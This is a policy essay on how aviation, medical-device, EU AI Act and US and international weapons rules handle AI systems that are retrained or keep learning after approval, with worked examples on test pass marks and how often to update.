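Speed is a reason to automate, but an automated system doesn't have to learn. In 2003, Patriot could fire without a separate human order by following written rules. Learning is more useful in a dogfight or when the enemy changes tactics. CONCORD's training runs took between 2.5 and 9 hours of simulator time, so a staff could retrain such a planner overnight, then test and freeze it before the next mission. Someone would first have to notice the new tactic and add it to the simulator.

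Under that arrangement, the system does not learn during combat, when the enemy may deliberately feed it misleading examples and a bad experiment can kill people. Frequent updates would also give an enemy less time to search a captured copy for blind spots like KataGo's.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines under close supervision and holds back more capable ones. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The paper proposes going further, towards the way many Western armies treat junior officers, where a commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

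This style of command suits robots that lose contact with their operators or outnumber them. But a commander trusts a lieutenant partly because they have trained together and can check that they understand an order the same way. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles.

### Foresight and the law

Critics reply that fighting involves judgments that a machine cannot make. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes an incident in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision. On a city street, a person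 crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

His story shows that human judgment can fail even with good information, so it can't establish that a machine would have done worse. It does show somebody taking responsibility at once, which a machine can't do. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there are fewer people and objects to confuse. The X-62A and Centaur flew in roughly those conditions. But Patriot's mistakes also happened in the sky, among thousands of friendly flights, so the amount of friendly and civilian traffic matters more than the altitude.

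The legal objection is about foresight. To judge proportionality, a commander has to estimate the civilian harm before the attack. Suppose a system will normally harm two civilians, but has a 5% chance of misreading the scene and harming 200. The expected harm is

$$0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 200 = 11.9$$

If the chance of misreading the scene is really 10%, the expected harm rises to 21.8, and if it is zero, the harm is 2. The commander's estimate therefore depends mainly on how often the system fails badly, which ordinary tests measure least well.

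Tests in similar conditions can support a usable estimate for a frozen system. A commander can also reduce the 200 by limiting where the system may fire and how many times. If the system keeps learning after the commander approves the attack, both the 5% and the 200 may change, so the approval may be based on outdated figures.

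## What do the rules require of systems that keep learning after approval?

Regulators can approve each version of a changing system before anyone uses it, approve a plan that specifies which changes its maker may make later, or approve the learning process itself. Most rules rely on approving each version. American medical law and the EU's AI Act also allow some changes that the maker planned in advance. Approving a learning process is still largely a research problem.

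To compare the rules, we can imagine a company that trains a small network by RL in a simulator and retrains it weekly on field data. One copy helps fly an aircraft, another sets the dose on an infusion pump, and a third steers an armed drone. Each copy does not change between updates.

### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The distinction doesn't depend on the training method, so an autopilot that was trained with rewards and then frozen is learned AI, while a supervised model that updates itself in flight is learning AI.

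The designer of a learned system may collect flight data, retrain the system and install the result, but every new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often the system can be updated. The FAA wants the checks on a revision to be proportionate, so a small update should need less work than the original approval, but its roadmap doesn't specify how much less.

Even one frozen version is hard to certify. Engineers normally trace each part of an aircraft's software back to a requirement, such as warning the pilot within two seconds. They can't do this for thousands of network weights. The FAA suggests heavy stress testing and is studying run-time assurance, which relies on a simpler backup controller. It also asks why the backup shouldn't fly all the time if it can guarantee safety. A good answer is that a backup may be able to climb away from the ground but not complete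 the flight.

Designers can't test every version of an aircraft system that keeps learning in use, because the later versions don't exist yet. The FAA says the checks would have to cover the learning process itself, and that new regulations might require active monitoring or repeated certification. It gives this work a lower priority than work on systems that stop learning before use. In 2024, it thought methods for the most safety-critical of those fixed systems might be ready in three to five years, while systems that keep learning would probably stay in early research for more than three years. A company that wants a certificate soon therefore has a strong reason to use a controller that doesn't learn after approval.

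The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also limits its guidance by the type of learning. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves advanced automation for later. EASA describes this guidance as usable but not definitive. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a step towards formal rules, covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without labels) but leaves RL for later. An autopilot trained with RL would therefore fall outside the proposal even if it never changed after training.

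The boundary between supervised and reinforcement learning (RL) is not always clear. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for example, learned from labels generated by a precomputed policy. A company could likewise train a network to copy an RL policy and describe the copy as supervised. The copy would inherit any fault in the original reward, so a regulator would need to examine where the labels came from as well as how closely the network reproduces them.

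EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which uses logic and explicit rules instead of learning everything from data.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its pump every week could therefore have to file 52 applications a year. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again.

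The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of each intended change, and whether it will apply to every device or vary between sites
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against stated criteria and installing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another

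The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan might cover retraining to improve accuracy or a new model of an existing sensor, but a pump for adults would normally need a new application before a hospital could use it for children.

The guidance covers both automatic changes and changes that people make, so a plan could in principle allow online learning. The company would still have to specify how the software tests each change and what happens if a test fails. This is realistic for nightly updates but much harder for a pump that changes its policy after every dose. When the FDA first proposed these plans in 2019, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically had locked algorithms. Permission for automatic changes doesn't mean that companies have since marketed devices that keep learning.

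A plan needs a carefully chosen pass mark because each repeated test gives a weak version of the model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a model that warns of low blood pressure must catch at least 85% of 400 new episodes to pass, and this week's version would catch only 83% in the long run. It has about a one in six chance of passing. If the company tests an equally weak version on fresh data every week, the chance that at least one passes within ten weeks is about 82%.

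The company can reduce this risk by requiring the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to be above 85%. With a one-sided interval, the same weak version would have to catch about 88% of the 400 episodes, and its chance of passing would fall to about 0.4% a week. Over a year of weekly attempts, it would still have about a 20% chance of passing at least once. The stricter test would also reject many good versions, so the company might need more data or fewer updates.

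The plan must also specify the baseline that each new version has to match. If each update is allowed a detection rate one percentage point below that of the previous version, ten updates can all pass and together lower the rate by ten points. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this.

Planned changes suit a supervised model better than a treatment policy because the updated model is easier to test. The company can check the blood-pressure warning against the next week's records of which patients had low pressure, provided staff haven't acted on the warnings. It could also test whether a new version of a dosing policy avoids known hazards, but any survival requirement would depend on the same uncertain estimates that made the AI Clinician look so good.

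In the United States, readable reasoning can also help exempt software that only advises from FDA regulation as a medical device. The law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. A pump that sets the dose itself doesn't qualify for this exclusion.

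### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside assessment, and AI for uses the Act lists, such as some hiring and policing tools. The Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law and excludes systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it, and halt the system in a safe state, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. If a patient depends on the drug a pump delivers, the pump would need something like a fixed backup dose and an alarm as well as a stop button.

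Article 15(4) addresses systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The policing program that sent patrols wherever it had already found crime created this kind of feedback loop. The police could create the same loop by refitting a frozen model each month, which may not count as a system that continues to learn. But even if the model is frozen between updates, Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

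Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

To satisfy this, the provider has to tell the assessor what may change in the pump and within what limits; writing that it "will improve with experience" isn't enough. For example, the documentation might fix the reward, the inputs and the maximum dose, allow the weights to change, and require each version to pass a stated set of tests. The provider doesn't have to predict the weights, because that would defeat the purpose of learning.

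The weekly updates to the imagined pump might not fall under this special rule, because the Act's introductory notes describe continued learning as automatic adaptation, while the company retrains and installs each version. The outcome should be similar either way, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also leaves out changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

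These duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026 for most of the uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

### American weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it.

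The directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a failure. This doesn't ban deep networks, because "relevant personnel" could include engineers with test records and special tools, even if an operator can't follow the network's calculations. The directive separately requires that operators have an understandable interface, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

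After the initial operational tests, further changes to a weapon must go through suitable checks to ensure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers must also identify any new "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system, and may have to test the weapon's behaviour in each one.

When software has distinct modes, testers can use a list of them to find what needs retesting. If engineers add a "return fire" mode to a drone that could previously only search, track and attack, testers know to examine the new mode. But retraining a network can change which vehicles the drone attacks in attack mode without changing the list, so testers can't rely on the list alone. They also need to compare the old and new versions on the same scenes, including rare ones.

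A modified weapon needs a new senior review, both before development and before fielding, if it differs substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. It may differ in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely countermeasures. The comparison is with the approved weapon, so many small updates could eventually require a new review. The directive doesn't say how large the difference must be. Officials could set a measurable limit when they first approve the weapon, such as a maximum share of test scenes in which a new version chooses a different target.

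The same directive requires tests to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Engineers can fix some faults without changing what officials approved, so those fixes don't need a new review. But a fix that needs a substantially different algorithm does, and commanders could be left with a faulty weapon while they wait. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

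### Exemptions, waivers and revision

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. A network that defends computers can therefore learn from every intrusion without being subject to the directive's tests. The directive probably wouldn't cover a planning program such as CONCORD, which recommends air strikes to a staff, if the program isn't part of a weapon system. Other laws and policies still apply to both.

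The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that defend crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets. This exemption depends on how the armed forces use a weapon, regardless of whether it learns. The warship that had to decide whether to save its last interceptor could therefore qualify even if its controller received a new policy every week, though it would still need the directive's ordinary tests. An armed drone that hunts vehicles by itself would normally need the review.

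Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current version for keeping the waiver and leaving key terms ambiguous. In 2023, Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement about the review process that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy and lethality to trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were less clear. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how officials would judge whether an updated algorithm differs "substantially". A legislative measure summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration.

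On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the existing reviews before development and fielding as current policy.

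An annual review could help the rules keep up with software, but the definitions of autonomous weapons are disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating them. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the process from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would bring more targeting software under the rules for weapons. The Minab strike is a reason to consider this proposal, since bad data can influence an attack long before anyone activates a missile.

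Congress may also write some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft in June that would make the directive's review a legal requirement. The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. If each report included a version number, investigators could see whether a fault began after a particular update.

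### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

The directive governs only American forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international rules. In 2021, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It also called for limits on the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack, and on the duration, area, scale and situations of their use.

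The ICRC's test concerns a weapon's effects, so a frozen network could pass if its users know enough about what the weapon will do in the permitted area. The effects must also be explained, which makes the test harder for an opaque network to pass than if a good test record were enough. A weapon that changes its own targeting after activation would have great difficulty passing, because the commander can't examine the policy that will choose the targets.

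Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics. One is that the weapon can learn from its environment and expand its functions beyond human expectations, and another is that people have no way to stop it. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover very few weapons. For example, it would still allow a drone that learned in combat but had a working stop command.

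The expert group's negotiating text relies on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase doesn't specify how much a weapon may change between a commander's approval and an attack.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Governments mandated the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding, and to report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding instrument.

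Existing law covers some changes to weapons. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be legal to use. The ICRC considers that this duty also applies to an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

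### A year of updates under each regime

Suppose the company starts with ordinary weekly retraining, then adds a sensor, extends the controller to a new use, and finally lets the controller update itself during operation. The table shows what would probably happen at each step, assuming the pump's approved plan covers only retraining and the drone isn't exempt from senior review.

| Change | Aircraft, FAA | Pump, FDA | Pump, EU AI Act | Armed drone, Directive 3000.09 |
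|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining for the same task | Safety assurance for each version | No new application if the version meets the plan | No new assessment if the provider planned the change | Tests for each version; senior review if the difference is substantial |
| An unplanned new sensor | Safety assurance for the changed system | New application if safety or effectiveness could change significantly | New assessment if it affects compliance | Tests; senior review if the algorithms differ substantially |
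| New flying conditions, child patients or new targets | Assurance for the new conditions | New application | New assessment if the intended purpose changes | Senior review if the difference is substantial |
| Learning during operation | No established method | Possible only with a plan that covers automatic changes | Possible within limits set at the first assessment | Very hard to fit with testing of changes |

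A hospital could therefore receive a weekly update without a new application, while an aircraft maker would still be collecting evidence for the same update. The medical rules aren't necessarily looser, because the FDA would already have examined the update process and should have rejected a weak plan. The aviation approach gives the regulator more chances to catch a bad version, but it also delays good ones.

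### When freezing is the greater risk

Delaying updates can itself cause harm, because a frozen model may become less accurate as conditions change. Wood and Hamilton observe that military models benefit from retraining on current battlefield data, but that testing a model can take longer than building the next version.

Suppose the company produces a version every week and a review takes six weeks. If the reviewers handle one version at a time and always start with the newest, each version they review is six weeks old when it goes into use and twelve weeks old when it is replaced. Five out of six versions are never used. The delay may matter little for a pump, but a drone could face an enemy that has changed its jamming several times since the version was produced.

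Updating quickly has its own cost. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to the data or training can alter a large model's behaviour in significant ways that are hard to interpret. A simple calculation shows how the two risks compare. Suppose each week without an update adds *d* mistakes to the weekly total, and each update has a probability *q* of introducing a fault that causes *h* mistakes before engineers remove it. With an update every *n* weeks, the average number of extra mistakes per week is roughly

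$$H(n) = \frac{dn}{2} + \frac{qh}{n}$$

The first term is the cost of an ageing model, and the second is the cost of faulty updates. The total is lowest when

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2qh}{d}}$$

If *d* is 0.5, *q* is 2% and *h* is 200, the best interval between updates is four weeks, which leads to 2 extra mistakes a week. Weekly updates would lead to 4.25 a week, and yearly updates to about 13. If an enemy adapts so fast that *d* rises to 8, the best interval falls to one week.

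The formula assumes that conditions change steadily and that every sound update restores the original performance, so it is only a rough guide. But it is useful for separating two questions that arguments about "red tape" often combine, because rapid change is a reason to update more often and a high risk of serious faults is a reason to test more. Better testing can also make frequent updates safer. If it cuts *q* from 2% to 0.5% in the original example, the best interval between updates falls from four weeks to two.

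Wood and Hamilton propose speeding up reviews without weakening them. Armed forces would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies for developers to consult. A company might then learn in its first month that a design won't satisfy the reviewers, instead of rebuilding several later versions. This seems useful, but an adviser who helped shape a design may be reluctant to reject it, so somebody else should make the final decision. Reviewers also need enough staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for operational testing by two thirds, which would make frequent updates harder to check, whatever the rules require.

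Regulators can also treat urgent corrections differently from improvements. If a drone starts mistaking buses for military lorries, commanders can ground it or limit it to areas without civilian traffic while engineers test a new network. Narrowing Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles before the 2003 war would have been a similar correction. Such restrictions are usually quicker to check than a retrained policy because they remove actions without adding new ones. They aren't always safe, since a drone that can't fire may leave troops undefended and a pump that can't raise the dose may harm its patient. The approval should therefore specify which restrictions staff may impose immediately and which backup will take over.
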